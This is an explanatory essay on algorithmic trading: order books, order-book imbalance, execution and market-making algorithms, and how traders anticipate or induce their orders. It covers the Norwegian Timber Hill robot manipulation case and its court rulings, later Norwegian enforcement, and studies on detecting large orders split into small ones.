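# Algorithmic trading as a record of algorithms exploiting other algorithms

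## How trading algorithms work and how others can read them

Algorithmic trading uses computer programs to decide when to buy or sell shares, futures and other assets, at what price and in what quantity. It spread as exchanges replaced their trading floors with electronic systems. Some programs only carry out a fund manager's decision. Others choose what to trade and sell it seconds after buying it, without anyone looking at the individual trade. Much of what a program responds to is therefore the output of other programs, and some traders earn money by predicting or provoking those programs' reactions.

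Japan requires the fastest trading firms to register, and it had 55 of them at the end of June 2025, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Trends in High-Speed Trading* (2025). In the first half of that year, these firms accounted for 32 to 37% of the monthly value of share trading in Tokyo, but for about 75% of new orders and 85% of cancellations. In futures and options on the Osaka Exchange, they sent about 99% of new orders and of cancellations. These figures exclude slower programs, so the share of algorithms as a whole is larger. In India, algorithms of all speeds produce over half of share trading on the National Stock Exchange and around 40% on its rival BSE, according to Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump in share*. An older study by the US futures regulator, summarised in Gizmodo's *The Vast Majority of All Futures Trading Is Now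 Automated*, examined eight markets of the exchange company CME and found that programs made at least 70% of trades in all of them except livestock.

### The limit order book

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell, ranked by price and then by time of arrival. A limit order names the worst price its sender will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody will yet trade at that price. A market order names no price and trades at once with whatever is waiting. Suppose the book for one share looks like this, with prices in dollars:

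| Shares wanted | Bid | Ask | Shares for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10.00 | 10.02 | 200 |
| 400 | 9.99 | 10.03 | 300 |
| 500 | 9.98 | 10.04 | 500 |

The best bid, the highest price anyone offers to pay, is 10.00. The best ask, the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell, is 10.02. The 2-cent gap is the spread, and the midpoint is 10.01, halfway between the two prices. The quantities waiting at each price are the book's depth.

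A market order to buy 600 shares arrives. The exchange fills it with the 200 shares at 10.02, then the 300 at 10.03, then 100 of the 500 at 10.04. The buyer pays 6,017 dollars, which is 5 dollars more than 600 shares would have cost at the best ask. The best ask is now 10.04, so the spread has doubled to 4 cents and the midpoint has risen to 10.02. The rise in the midpoint is the order's price impact, which may fade as new sellers arrive or grow if other traders take the purchase as a sign of good news.

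Many programs condense the book into a single number, the order-book imbalance:

I = (B − A) / (B + A)

B is the quantity buyers are waiting to buy, and A is the quantity sellers are waiting to sell. At the best prices in the table, before the market order, I = (600 − 200) / (600 + 200) = 0.5. A program can also add up several price levels. Over all three rows, B is 1,500 and A is 1,000, so I = 0.2. I ranges from −1, when only sellers are waiting, to +1, when only buyers are.

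A positive imbalance tends to come before a price rise, partly for a mechanical reason. If market orders to buy and to sell arrive equally often, the 200 shares on offer will usually run out before the 600 shares wanted, and the ask will then move up. *Limit Order Strategic Placement with Adverse Selection Risk and the Role of Latency* (2016) gives this explanation and reports that, in AstraZeneca shares, the price move over the next 50 trades rose in line with the imbalance. In *Instantaneous order impact and high-frequency strategy optimization in limit order books* (2017), the signal lost all predictive value for further moves once the midpoint had changed twice.

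The predicted price move is also small. *Trade arrival dynamics and quote imbalance in a limit order book* (2013) found that the average move is typically well below the spread, even when the book is very lopsided. A trader who bought at 10.02 on this signal and sold at the bid would therefore usually lose money. The imbalance is more useful for timing. A program that is going to buy anyway can buy sooner when the imbalance is high, and one with a sell order in the book can cancel it before the price rises. Traders do behave this way. Gould and Bonart's *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (2015) cites research on the Nasdaq exchange in which market orders to buy arrived considerably faster when the imbalance was strongly positive. A trader can therefore have some influence over what others do next by placing an order that changes the imbalance.

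### The main kinds of program and what they reveal

A pension fund that wants 60,000 of the shares in the table cannot buy them all at once without driving the price far up. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) that if the fund reveals its full interest too early, the price rises before it can finish buying, but if it does nothing, it buys no shares. Funds usually handle this with an execution algorithm, a program that splits one large order into many small ones. It might buy 600 shares a minute for 100 minutes. Each order looks ordinary by itself, but after twenty identical purchases at identical intervals, an observer can guess the size and timing of the next one.

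Real execution algorithms vary the size and timing of their orders to avoid this, but they don't fully succeed. In *Are high-frequency traders anticipating the order flow?* (2016), Matteo Aquilina and Carla Ysusi, economists at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, studied a year of order records for 120 British shares. If orders for immediate execution arrived at random within each second, every millisecond would hold 0.10% of them, but the orders bunched just after the start of the second. Trading also jumped on the hour and half-hour, though scheduled news may explain some of that. Some slower firms regularly sent orders to different exchanges a few milliseconds apart.

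Such regularity does not always help an opponent. The two economists could see which firm had sent each order, but traders in the market see orders without names. The economists found that high-frequency traders jumped in between one slow firm's closely spaced orders no more often than at other times. Over seconds and tens of seconds, the fast firms did tend to buy before the slow ones, but they may have reacted faster to the same news. Institutional investors in Japan still complain of chronic "information leakage" to fast traders, according to Global Trading's *Japanese buyside traders seek defence against HFT*.

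A market maker continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. In the book above, a program that buys 100 shares at 10.00 and sells them at 10.02 makes 2 dollars. Its main danger is adverse selection, which means that the people most eager to accept its price often know that the price is wrong. The economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom worked out the consequences in 1985.

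Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either 9.90 or 10.10, with equal odds. One trader in five knows which, and the other four buy or sell at random. If the true value is high, the next order is a purchase with probability 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6. If it is low, that probability is 0.4. A purchase therefore raises the chance of the high value from 50% to 60%, and the share's expected value from 10.00 to 10.02. A market maker who sells below 10.02 loses money on average, even though most customers trade at random. A second purchase raises the expected value to about 10.04, so the market maker has to raise the price after the first purchase to avoid an average loss on the second.

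The spread in this example exists only to cover losses to informed traders. The same reasoning explains the SEC's observation that firms that supply quotes like to trade with individual investors, whom they presume to know less about short-term price movements than professionals do. On an anonymous exchange, a program cannot choose its customers this way, so it has to respond to every purchase as if the buyer might know something. An uninformed buyer therefore moves its price as far as an informed one. An observer can measure the size of a market maker's response by making a few small trades. This was easy to do with a robot on the Oslo exchange that moved its price after every trade.

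High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade very fast, hold positions briefly and usually end the day with none. They rent space for their servers next to the exchange's own and cancel most orders soon after sending them. Many market makers are high-frequency traders, but the category is much wider. In Tokyo, by the Financial Services Agency's count, market making is only about 15% of high-speed traders' business, and bets on the direction of prices are about 45%. Their programs often respond to an imbalance between buy and sell orders, or to a run of trades, within a fraction of a second. This speed protects them from some opponents, but no person reviews the response before it happens, so a false signal that fits the program's rule sets off the same order as a true one.

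### Anticipating and inducing

A trader who has worked out a trading program's rule can profit by anticipating its orders or by inducing them. Anticipating means taking a position ahead of an order that the program would send anyway. Inducing means supplying an input, such as a trade or a displayed offer, that causes the program to send an order it would not otherwise have sent.

The SEC used the term "order anticipation" for a firm detecting a large buyer or seller and trading first. Suppose a trader has recognised the pension fund's purchases and expects it to buy another 600 shares within the minute. The trader buys the 200 shares at 10.02 and the 300 at 10.03 for 5,013 dollars, and immediately offers all 500 at 10.03. The fund's program buys them for 5,015 dollars, as expected, and then buys its last 100 shares at 10.04. The fund has paid 6,019 dollars instead of 6,017, and the extra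 2 dollars are the trader's profit. If the price falls, the trader can try to sell to the fund, which is still buying. The SEC compared this to a free option, because the victim's demand limits the trader's losses.

The SEC applied the term "order anticipator" only to traders who break no duty. A broker who trades ahead of a client's order commits front running, which was already illegal. Order anticipators use pattern-recognition software on public data, or they "ping" the market with small orders to detect large hidden ones. The SEC's release quoted a 2003 treatise that called them "parasitic traders". Aquilina and Ysusi were less sure that order anticipation harms society. If a fund is buying on news that everyone will have in an hour, anticipators only reduce the reward for learning it slightly early. If the fund's research has found something that nobody else would have, they discourage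 useful work.

Trading on a stale quote is also a form of anticipation. A stale quote is an offer left at an old price after news has changed what the asset is worth. The offer is already in the order book, so a faster trader only has to reach it before its owner withdraws it.

In momentum ignition, as the SEC describes it, a firm builds a position, sends a burst of orders and trades to start a rapid price move that draws in other traders, and then closes its position by trading against them. The targets may be programs that follow trends, or stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. When triggered, these orders push the price down further. The SEC thought thinly traded shares were the most exposed, since a small amount of buying or selling moves their price.

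Spoofing also induces other algorithms to trade, but it can do so with orders that never trade themselves. A spoofer who wants to buy at a low price might display an offer to sell 1,000 shares at 10.03. Buyers would have to take the 200 shares at 10.02 first, so they are unlikely to reach the spoofer's offer before it is cancelled. Over the three price levels in the table, the offer raises A from 1,000 to 2,000 and lowers the imbalance from 0.2 to about −0.14. A program that sells when the imbalance turns negative now sells to the spoofer's genuine bid at 10.00, and the spoofer cancels the offer. The SEC's release mentioned spoofing only briefly, as one way to ignite momentum, saying that rapid orders and cancellations might "spoof" other traders' algorithms into action. Later in 2010, US law gave spoofing its own definition.

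Cancelled orders alone do not identify a spoofer. According to the same release, ordinary market-making programs cancel 90% or more of their orders, often within a second, because they keep adjusting their quotes. Spoofers differ from market makers in their intent when placing an order, which the order book does not record.

Predatory trading, which exploits or worsens another trader's need to buy or sell, can involve anticipating that trader's orders or inducing new ones. Suppose lenders have ordered a fund to raise cash by selling shares. A rival who sells first and buys back later at a lower price is anticipating sales that were coming anyway. But if the rival's own selling lowers the price so far that the lenders demand more cash, the rival has induced the further sales the fund must make to raise it.

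### Why firms run predictable programs

Using a predictable algorithm can still be sensible. A simple rule costs little to write, and its owner can test it on past data and see quickly when it has gone wrong. Some algorithms are more elaborate, and ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, referred in a 2026 briefing to the "extended use" of artificial intelligence in algorithmic trading. These programs cost more to build and check, so they have to bring in enough extra money to justify the expense.

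The pension fund may not find it worthwhile to hide its orders better. The trader in the example cost it 2 dollars on a purchase of about 6,000, or 0.03%. If the same thing had happened on all 100 purchases, the fund would have paid an extra 200 dollars on about 600,000. It could hide better by trading at irregular times, but then it might finish late, after the price had moved for other reasons. Aquilina and Ysusi similarly point out that some investors care more about certainty of execution than about small differences in price, and that some may have decided that adapting to faster rivals is not worth it.

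The market maker has less choice. No one could manipulate a program that never moved its price after a trade, but informed traders would keep buying from it at 10.02 while the share was worth 10.10. The market maker's owner can make the price move less after each trade, tie the move to the size of the trade or add some randomness, but each change slightly weakens protection against informed traders. The right size of move depends on how many informed traders there are, which the owner has to estimate. If the estimate is too high, the price moves too far after each trade, and a trader who knows nothing about the company can buy in small steps, sell at the raised price and repeat until the owner notices.

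## The Norwegian day traders and Timber Hill's pricing robot

Between November 2007 and March 2008, two Norwegian day traders made money from a market-making program by raising its price with small purchases and then selling back to it at the higher price. The program belonged to Timber Hill, a unit of the US broker Interactive Brokers. It quoted bid and ask prices all day on the Oslo exchange for the thinly traded shares of the shipowners Odfjell and Wilh. Wilhelmsen and the energy company Hafslund. Prosecutors charged both men with market manipulation. The Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett) cleared them by three votes to two in *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), which describes the trades in detail.

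The two men, Peder Veiby and Svend Egil Larsen, did not know each other. According to TradeWinds, Veiby was paying for his business studies by trading, and Larsen was a professional day trader. Each noticed that the robot moved both of its prices after any trade, even if it had sold only a few shares and most of its offer remained. They guessed that a computer was setting the prices, and neither needed to see its code to spot the pattern. Information Age quotes Larsen as calling the system "fairly obvious" to anyone who had traded against it a few times.

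### How the trades worked

A trader first bought a fairly large lot at the robot's ordinary ask. The robot raised its bid and ask, and the trader saw from the confirmation that Timber Hill had been the seller. The trader then bought far fewer shares at the new ask, and the robot withdrew the rest of its offer and raised both prices again. After several more small purchases, the robot's bid was well above what the trader had paid for the large lot, and the trader sold everything back. Both men also did the reverse, selling a large lot, pushing the price down with small sales and buying back cheaply.

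Suppose the robot bids 99 kroner and asks 100, and moves both prices by 0.5 after each trade:

| Trade | Price | Robot's bid and ask afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 1,000 | 100 | 99.5 / 100.5 |
| Buy 10 | 100.5 | 100 / 101 |
| Buy 10 | 101 | 100.5 / 101.5 |
| Buy 10 | 101.5 | 101 / 102 |
| Buy 10 | 102 | 101.5 / 102.5 |
| Buy 10 | 102.5 | 102 / 103 |
| Buy 10 | 103 | 102.5 / 103.5 |
| Sell 1,000 | 102.5 | 102 / 103 |
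| Sell 60 | 102 | 101.5 / 102.5 |

The trader pays 106,105 kroner and receives 108,620, a profit of 2,515. All but 15 kroner of this comes from the large lot.

Write s for the spread, d for the robot's step and n for the number of small purchases. The bid starts s below the price of the large lot and rises by d after each of the n + 1 purchases, so the gain on each share in the large lot is

(n + 1)d − s

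In the example this is 7 × 0.5 − 1 = 2.5. The trader therefore profits only if the purchases move the robot's prices by more than the spread. One small purchase would have raised the bid only to 100, the price the trader paid. A second would have raised it to 100.5, for a gain of 500 kroner on the large lot and a loss of 15 on the small ones. The trader also has to pay the broker.

The robot's weakness was that its formula did not include the number of shares in each small purchase. If the robot had raised its prices by 0.5 for every 1,000 shares it sold, the 60 extra shares would have lifted the bid by only 0.03, to 99.53. The trader would then have lost 470 kroner on the large lot.

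The robot also lowered its prices after each sale, which worked against the traders when they sold. They could sell only as many shares at a time as it was bidding for. If it bid for 250 at a time, they would have to sell the large lot in the example in four parts, at 102.5, 102, 101.5 and 101, and their total profit would fall to 1,675 kroner.

Other traders could also make the plan fail. If someone else had been offering shares at 101, the small purchases would have gone to that seller and the robot's prices would have stopped rising. The judgment therefore attributes the gains to thin trading in these shares as well as to the robot's programming. The day traders also had to finish quickly, often within a few minutes, and they sometimes lost money.

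### Comparison with momentum ignition

Momentum ignition is profitable only if other traders join the price move that the manipulator starts. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares of a busier stock at 100 and then 500 more at an average of 101. The rise sets off several trend-following programs, which buy all 1,500 shares from the trader at 102.5. The trader makes 3,250. If the programs do not react, the trader has to sell at the old bid of 99 or lower and loses at least 2,000. With these figures, the programs must react in at least 38% of attempts for the trader to break even.

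The Norwegian trades followed the same sequence, but the price rose only when the trader bought. Trend-following programs buy because the price has risen, and their purchases push it up further. Timber Hill's robot did not buy in response to a rise. It only changed its quotes, so the trader had to make another purchase for each further step. The trader profited because each step took a purchase of only 10 shares but applied to all 1,000 shares in the large lot.

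Momentum ignition also requires a crowd of other traders to sell to, whereas Veiby and Larsen sold to the same robot they had bought from and did best when nobody else was trading. *Robotsaken* (Kjøde, 2010), a presentation by the Oslo exchange's head of investigations, reports that only three member firms took part in all the cases the exchange examined, and that in most of them those three accounted for 80 to 90% of the volume. The robot was also far more predictable than a crowd, which made the trades less risky than momentum ignition usually is.

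### From the exchange's alarms to the Supreme Court

The trades repeatedly set off automatic alarms in the exchange's surveillance system. The surveillance department discussed the pattern several times that winter and assigned an investigator in February 2008. On 14 March, trading in Odfjell became so heavy and volatile that the head of the department halted it. Larsen later said he had drawn attention by placing some larger trades while "bored in Florida", according to *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, a Financial Times report reposted by AmCham Norway.

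The exchange looked into well over 100 instances. Prosecutors charged Veiby with 42 and Larsen with 30. Veiby's gross gain was 243,000 kroner and Larsen's was 156,442, an average of about 5,500 kroner per charged instance. In October 2010, Oslo District Court gave Veiby a suspended sentence of 120 days and Larsen one of 90, and confiscated 270,000 kroner in total.

The traders' lawyers had argued that Timber Hill, not the traders, had set the new prices. The District Court replied that the traders knew how the robot would respond and had made the small purchases only to get that response. It added that the charge was misleading the market, not misleading Timber Hill. In *The Case of the Stupid Robot*, the literary scholar Frode Helmich Pedersen argues that this is inconsistent. The trades could mislead the market only by first misleading the robot, Pedersen argues, and the court treated the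 robot as a mere tool, which cannot be misled. But someone who holds a match to a thermometer can mislead the people who read it without deceiving the thermometer. Pedersen's stronger objection is that the District Court had no evidence that the trades affected anyone else in the market.

The Court of Appeal acquitted both men in October 2011. It agreed that they had caused the price changes on purpose, but stressed that every trade was real and that Timber Hill had received correct information about each price and quantity. In its view, the robot reacted as it did because Timber Hill had programmed it badly and the staff supposed to watch it had not stepped in. The prosecutors appealed to the Supreme Court on the interpretation of the law.

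### What all five judges accepted

The Norwegian statute, which implemented a European directive, banned trades and orders that gave misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and those that secured a price at an "abnormal or artificial" level. All five Supreme Court judges found that the conduct fitted both descriptions.

Judge Webster, who wrote for the majority, accepted that many people buy shares only to profit from short-term price swings, but Veiby and Larsen had made their small purchases to create the swing. The court's two expert witnesses had said that a rational observer would have seen through the pattern, because a buyer who really wanted more shares would have taken everything on offer at the current price before paying a higher one. Webster thought that only a trained eye would notice this, partly because other traders could see which broker was buying but not that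 a single customer was behind all the orders.

The Court of Appeal had ruled that traders "secure" an artificial price only if it lasts for some time. The Supreme Court rejected this, relying on a 2011 ruling by the European Union's Court of Justice that an artificial price need not last for any particular time. In that case, a trader had kept a share's price at 73 euros for one second and bought 4,350 shares, and the price soon settled at 80.15 euros.

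### Why the judges split

The majority acquitted the men under a general principle of Norwegian criminal law, which excuses conduct that fits the words of a ban but which the legislature did not mean to punish. Webster's main example was an investor who splits a large purchase into small orders to keep the price from rising. Those orders give a misleading picture of demand, so the ban, read literally, would cover the pension fund's execution algorithm, though nobody thinks such a fund should be punished. The judges therefore had to decide whether the day traders' conduct was closer to order splitting or to ordinary manipulation.

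Webster acknowledged that the two men had clearly meant to move the price and had no respectable purpose for it. Norway's Supreme Court weighed this against the small scale of the trading and the experts' view that it had done little harm. If the traders had bought everything on offer at the best price, others might have concluded that the share was underpriced. The experts thought others had seen no such signal because the two men usually bought only part of what was on offer. This is hard to reconcile with Webster's earlier finding that the activity could have led others to believe there was special interest in the shares.

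Judge Tønder, writing for the two dissenters, cited the only concrete evidence that the trading affected anyone besides Timber Hill. The head of derivatives at the bank DNB had contacted the exchange several times, and swings in one of the shares had moved the prices of the bank's derivatives. Tønder did not show that DNB had lost money, and thought any loss would be hard to establish. He thought the men were guilty whether or not it had, because they had repeatedly created false prices as a business.

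The judges also disagreed about how much weight to give the opinion of other traders. The experts and several market participants had said that people in the market generally accepted such conduct, and Webster added that the men had traded openly and given no false information. Tønder doubted that "full openness" was a fitting description. He also found it unclear whether the market participants approved of this kind of trading in general or only thought these trades had done little damage. In any case, the approval that counted under the statute was the financial regulator's, and the regulator had not approved the practice.

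According to the majority, the traders had helped the market by removing an inefficiency, because Timber Hill no longer changed its prices after every trade. Tønder answered that they had exploited the weakness for months until the exchange caught them, when they could have reported it to the regulator. The evidence from the appeal hearing favours him. A witness from Timber Hill said that employees were supposed to oversee the robot and adjust it, but that these trades had probably gone "under the radar" because the sums were small and the shares were rarely traded. According to Pedersen, the company corrected the program only after the exchange alerted it, so its losses alone had not prompted the correction.

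The dissent also rejected the comparison with exploiting a bad human trader, which is legal. A person who traded like the robot would soon notice the losses and stop, but the robot could not, so the false prices continued until someone responsible for it discovered the fault. Webster answered that a firm may reasonably choose a program that loses some money to clever opponents if a better one would cost more than those losses. She hesitated to use criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to such a program. Her argument fits the economics of running a simple trading rule, but the witness's account suggests that Timber Hill had overlooked this weakness, not accepted it as a cost. Still, Timber Hill had decided how closely to watch the robot, and it could have capped its losses far more easily than other traders could have judged which of the robot's prices they were allowed to exploit.

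Webster wrote that she had reached her conclusion "in doubt". Two judges joined her and one joined Tønder. By then, trading robots were no longer unusual in Oslo. The journalist Sverre Rørvik Nilsen recalls almost no automated trading there in 2008, but *Roboter på børs* (Nilsen, 2013) found that programs placed over 95% of the exchange's orders in November 2011.

### After the acquittal

In a presentation a month later, the prosecutor, Tor Henning Rustan Knudsen, asked whether people were now free to manipulate the market when their counterparty was a robot. Knudsen (2012), in *Robotsaken*, stressed that all five judges had found that the conduct breached the wording of the ban, and that the outcome had depended on the facts of the case. Larsen's lawyer was also dissatisfied, because the court had not made the legal boundary clearer. A later US criminal case over the exploitation of other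 traders' Ethereum bots ended in acquittal in 2026.

A later Norwegian prosecution, over a bond fund that sold some bonds cheaply and then bought more of them, tested the same European directive. In 2020 the EFTA Court, which interprets European market rules for Norway, told the Norwegian court to look mainly at a trade's effect on the market, not at the trader's motive (Hansen, 2020, *EFTA Court rules on market manipulation after MAD*). Under this approach a real trade can still be manipulation, but prosecutors have to prove a significant effect, and bad intent alone is not enough. That would have helped Veiby and Larsen, because their intent was the clearest part of the case against them.

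Norway's financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, has since read the acquittal narrowly. In its *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*, it decided to fine a trader who had moved other participants' quotes, often an algorithm's, mostly with orders that never traded. On 12 August 2024, the trader placed a series of sell orders in the shipping company Eidesvik Offshore. The best ask fell from 17.96 to 17.78 kroner within 17 seconds as others responded. Three seconds later the trader bought at 17.76, and a second after that began cancelling the sell orders. The trader then did the same in the other direction.

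In the first 55 minutes of that day, the trader entered or changed orders 644 times, made 33 trades and gained 10,189 kroner. *Aktuelle vedtak innen markedsmanipulasjon* (Beichmann and Skaane, 2026) reports that none of the trades was in the same direction as the orders that had moved the price. The regulator found that the 2012 judgment did not help the trader, because Veiby and Larsen had made real trades and the court had applied an older law. The regulator also did not regard the trader's conduct as generally accepted in the market.

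Regulators can treat real trades as manipulation too. The regulator did so under the newer European rules with a run of small purchases of shares in the company Hynion, according to Finansdepartementet (2025), the finance ministry's decision on the buyer's appeal. It reasoned that the buyer had several times seen the price rise after such purchases and must have realised they were likely to mislead others.

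## Detecting large orders that are executed in small pieces

Veiby and Larsen knew which program they were trading against because their trade confirmations named Timber Hill. But a trader who hopes to profit from a pension fund's purchases first has to find them among many other people's anonymous orders. Economists call the fund's whole order the parent order, or metaorder, and its pieces child orders. The parent order never appears in the order book, so an observer has to infer it from the traces its child orders leave.

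### How a large order leaves traces

*When AI Trading Agents Compete* (Jafree, Jain and Firoozye, 2025) describes the standard schedules that execution algorithms commonly follow. A time-weighted (TWAP) program buys equal amounts at equal intervals, as when the pension fund buys 600 shares a minute for 100 minutes to reach 60,000. A volume-weighted (VWAP) program buys more at the times of day when trading has usually been heavy. A percentage-of-volume program keeps its purchases at a constant percentage of all trading. If its target is 10% and everyone else trades 5,400 shares in a minute, it buys 600, and if they trade 10,800, it buys 1,200. A rival can therefore make it buy faster by trading more.

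Equal slices have a mathematical justification. Suppose each share bought raises the price permanently by θ dollars, and the fund buys Q shares in pieces of q₁, q₂, …, qₙ. Compared with buying everything at the starting price, the extra cost is

(θ/2) × (Q² + q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²)

For a given number of pieces, the sum of squares is smallest when all pieces are equal. With θ = 0.0001, buying 600 shares as 300 and 300 costs an extra 27 dollars, compared with 31 for 500 and 100. The economists Dimitris Bertsimas and Andrew Lo proved that equal slices are best under these conditions, but Sağlam (2020), in *Order anticipation around predictable trades*, points out that they assumed no rival was watching.

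Some schedules are so regular that a person can see them on a price chart. On 19 July 2012, the prices of Coca-Cola, IBM, McDonald's and Apple fell and rose in alternate half-hours, probably because of an execution algorithm. One of the lows in Coca-Cola came a few minutes early, which Sağlam takes as a sign that other traders had spotted the pattern. Programs also leave traces within each minute. Trading volume in E-mini futures, which are contracts on the S&P 500 share index, bunched near the start of the minute in 2010 and 2011, according to CXO Advisory's summary of work by Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara. Fast traders could measure the imbalance between purchases and sales at that moment, guess which side the large orders were on and trade ahead of them.

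Order splitting also produces long runs of purchases or sales. Clark-Joseph (2012) reports in *Exploratory Trading* that, in the same futures, when one order that executes immediately is a purchase, the next such order is also a purchase about 75% of the time. *Why is the estimation of metaorder impact with public market data so challenging?* (2025) attributes such runs mostly to parent orders of very different sizes executing at the same time. If that is right, one child order does not cause the next, because the fund had already decided on both. So a trader who sends a single purchase to imitate a large buyer should not expect more purchases to follow, even though a statistical model fitted to past orders would predict them.

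### Inferring that more orders are coming

Suppose a large buyer is active in a stock one-tenth of the time. Purchases make up 75% of the orders that trade immediately when the buyer is active, and 50% otherwise. Each purchase therefore multiplies the odds that a large buyer is active by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. The odds start at 1 to 9, so five purchases in a row raise the probability from 10% to 46%, and ten raise it to 86%.

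An observer can detect the buyer much sooner if the purchases are regularly timed. Suppose the observer looks for a purchase of exactly 600 shares in the first second of each minute. If the fund's program makes one in 90% of minutes, and one occurs by chance in 10%, each sighting multiplies the odds that the program is running by nine. The first sighting raises the probability from 10% to 50%, and the second raises it to 90%.

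Even an observer who is sure about the buyer can lose money. The order may be nearly finished, leaving little buying to push the price higher. The risk also depends on why the fund is buying. If it has learned something about the company, the price stays up after the last purchase, and a trader who joined in late can still sell at a profit. Economists call this back-running. If the fund merely had cash to invest, the price tends to fall back, so the trader has to sell before the fund has finished.

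### Small test trades

In E-mini futures, the direction of the next orders is easy to predict but seldom worth trading on, because so many contracts are waiting in the book that most orders don't move the price. Clark-Joseph argues that some high-frequency traders find out when the price is about to move by sending a small order and watching whether new offers replace the ones it took.

In Clark-Joseph's model, the supply of waiting offers is thin with probability u. A wave of purchases or sales arrives with probability v, and it moves the price by one tick, the smallest possible step, only if supply is thin. The trader can trade up to N contracts ahead of the wave, at a cost of α ticks each. Testing with one contract first brings an expected net gain of

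Nvu(1 − α) − α

Suppose u = 0.3, v = 0.5, α = 0.6 and N = 100. Trading ahead of every wave would lose an average of 0.3 ticks per contract. Testing first brings in an average of 6 ticks and costs 0.6 ticks. The test is profitable on average if the trader can follow it with more than 10 contracts.

Other traders also see the small order, but they learn less from it. If sellers withdraw their offers after a purchase, an onlooker can't tell whether the sellers reacted to the purchase or whether they and the buyer reacted to the same news. The trader who sent the order as a test knows that no news prompted it.

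The evidence comes from the US futures regulator's records for September to November 2010, which identified the account behind each order. Eight of the 30 high-frequency accounts made money overall on orders that traded immediately, but all eight lost money on the smallest of these orders. Orders of 20 contracts or fewer made up 61% of these accounts' immediately traded orders but under 5% of the volume. They cost each account about $7,150 a day, roughly 7% of its daily profit. More than half of the small orders moved the account further from a zero position, so the traders were not simply using them to close out positions.

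Clark-Joseph then checked whether the small orders had been informative. Changes in the order book after an account's own small order helped explain its profits on later, larger orders, but did little or nothing to help explain anyone else's. The gains explained by a simple measure of those changes covered only 4 to 33% of the losses on small orders. In a simulation that also counted the bad trades a trader would have avoided, the gains were about 15% larger than the losses. However, that simulation combined the test orders of all eight accounts, and none of them could have seen which of the others' orders were tests.

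The futures traders used these small trades to measure how easily the price would move when other people's orders arrived, whereas Veiby and Larsen used theirs in Oslo to raise the price.

### Evidence over milliseconds and seconds

Michael Lewis's book *Flash Boys* popularised the claim that fast traders see a fund's order arrive at one exchange and race ahead of it to the next. Aquilina and Ysusi found no systematic sign of this in Britain. Fast traders there traded ahead or changed their offers in fewer than 7% of the gaps between a slow firm's closely spaced orders, about as often as they did at other times.

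This does not settle whether the claim is true in the United States, where it originated. US rules require exchanges to pass an order on if a competitor displays a better price, which makes the order's next destination easier to guess. Britain has no such rule, and its exchanges are within a few miles of each other, so a fast trader has less time to get ahead of an order.

Over periods of seconds, the British results look more like anticipation. For each trade that a slow firm started with a fast firm, Aquilina and Ysusi counted how many of the previous ten trades the same fast firm had started. The share was about 4% before small and medium-sized trades and about 8% before the largest. One would expect this if the fast firm bought first and then sold to the slow one.

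They also repeated a test that the economist Nicholas Hirschey had devised for Nasdaq. For each second, Hirschey identified the tenth of stocks that fast traders were buying most aggressively and the tenth they were selling most aggressively. In the 2009 Nasdaq data, slower traders tended to trade in the same direction afterward. The British data for 2013 showed the same pattern, but more weakly. Slower firms may have learned to hide their orders better by then, and different market rules may also have contributed. The test alone cannot show whether fast traders were anticipating orders or only reacting sooner to the same news.

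*Essays on Market Microstructure* (Bae, 2015) examines 36,164 trades by large traders in Korean index futures over 66 days in 2009. Short-term traders consistently anticipated large traders who built up large positions quickly and who began with small trades in the same direction.

### Evidence over hours

Van Kervel and Menkveld (2017) studied longer orders in *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*, using the trades of four large investors in 30 Swedish stocks from January 2011 to March 2013. The exchange published the member firms behind every trade at the end of each day, so the researchers could also follow ten high-frequency firms by name. On average, each of the 5,136 parent orders was worth 2.2 million dollars and was executed in 156 child trades over a little more than four hours.

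When an investor was buying, the ten firms together at first sold a net 20,000 dollars' worth of shares or so, as market makers would. After about seven hours they switched to buying, and by 20 hours they had built up a long position of about 300,000 dollars. They behaved similarly when an investor was selling, though they switched earlier. But only about a sixth of the purchases and a tenth of the sales were still running after seven hours.

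Van Kervel and Menkveld matched each order with a period of similar volume, volatility and price changes in the same stock, when none of the four investors was trading. The fast firms' initial selling also appeared in these periods, but their later buying mostly did not. The firms joined the long orders significantly only in the third of cases where the price stayed furthest in the investor's favour a day after the last trade. This pattern fits back-running, but it would also appear if the fast firms had reached the same view of the company from other data, because the matched periods don't control for private research.

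The Swedish setting may also have made detection easier. The trading day lasts about eight hours, so any order that took longer continued into a second day. By then, anyone could look up which brokers had been buying the share, though not which clients they were buying for.

When fast firms' trading alongside an order was one standard deviation higher, the order cost the investor 4,480 dollars more, about equal to the total cost of an average order. The ten firms' gross profit rose by only 850 dollars. Some of the difference may have gone to other traders. Van Kervel and Menkveld acknowledge that the causation may also run partly the other way, because an order that moves the price a lot is easier to notice. After the fast firms switched to trading alongside an order, the investors' share of trading volume fell from 20% to 11%. The economists interpret this as a reaction to being noticed,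 but an investor who has already bought most of what it wants might slow down anyway.

### Evidence from costs

A rule change in Canada provides better evidence about cause and effect. In April 2012, the regulator IIROC began charging traders in proportion to the number of messages they sent to exchanges, and high-frequency traders sent about 20% fewer. *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2019) measures the effect on trading costs using about 1.2 million institutional trades. The part of the cost that grows with an order's size fell by about 15%, and by 28% for the investors whose past trades had been most profitable. The part that does not depend on size rose by about 3 basis points (hundredths of a percent), because spreads widened. Orders above about 2 million dollars became cheaper to execute, and smaller ones became more expensive.

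The fee discouraged every kind of quote change, so these figures do not show how much of the effect came from detecting large orders. Korajczyk and Murphy have more direct evidence of detection. Past returns and imbalances, which anyone can observe, predicted when a large order was running, and fast traders' positions moved in line with the prediction. During a large order, fast traders also unwound 32% of an ordinary-sized position every 15 minutes, compared with 22% at other times. Korajczyk and Murphy attribute the difference to information the traders inferred from the order. But trading is usually heavier while a large order is running, and that alone would make positions easier to unwind.

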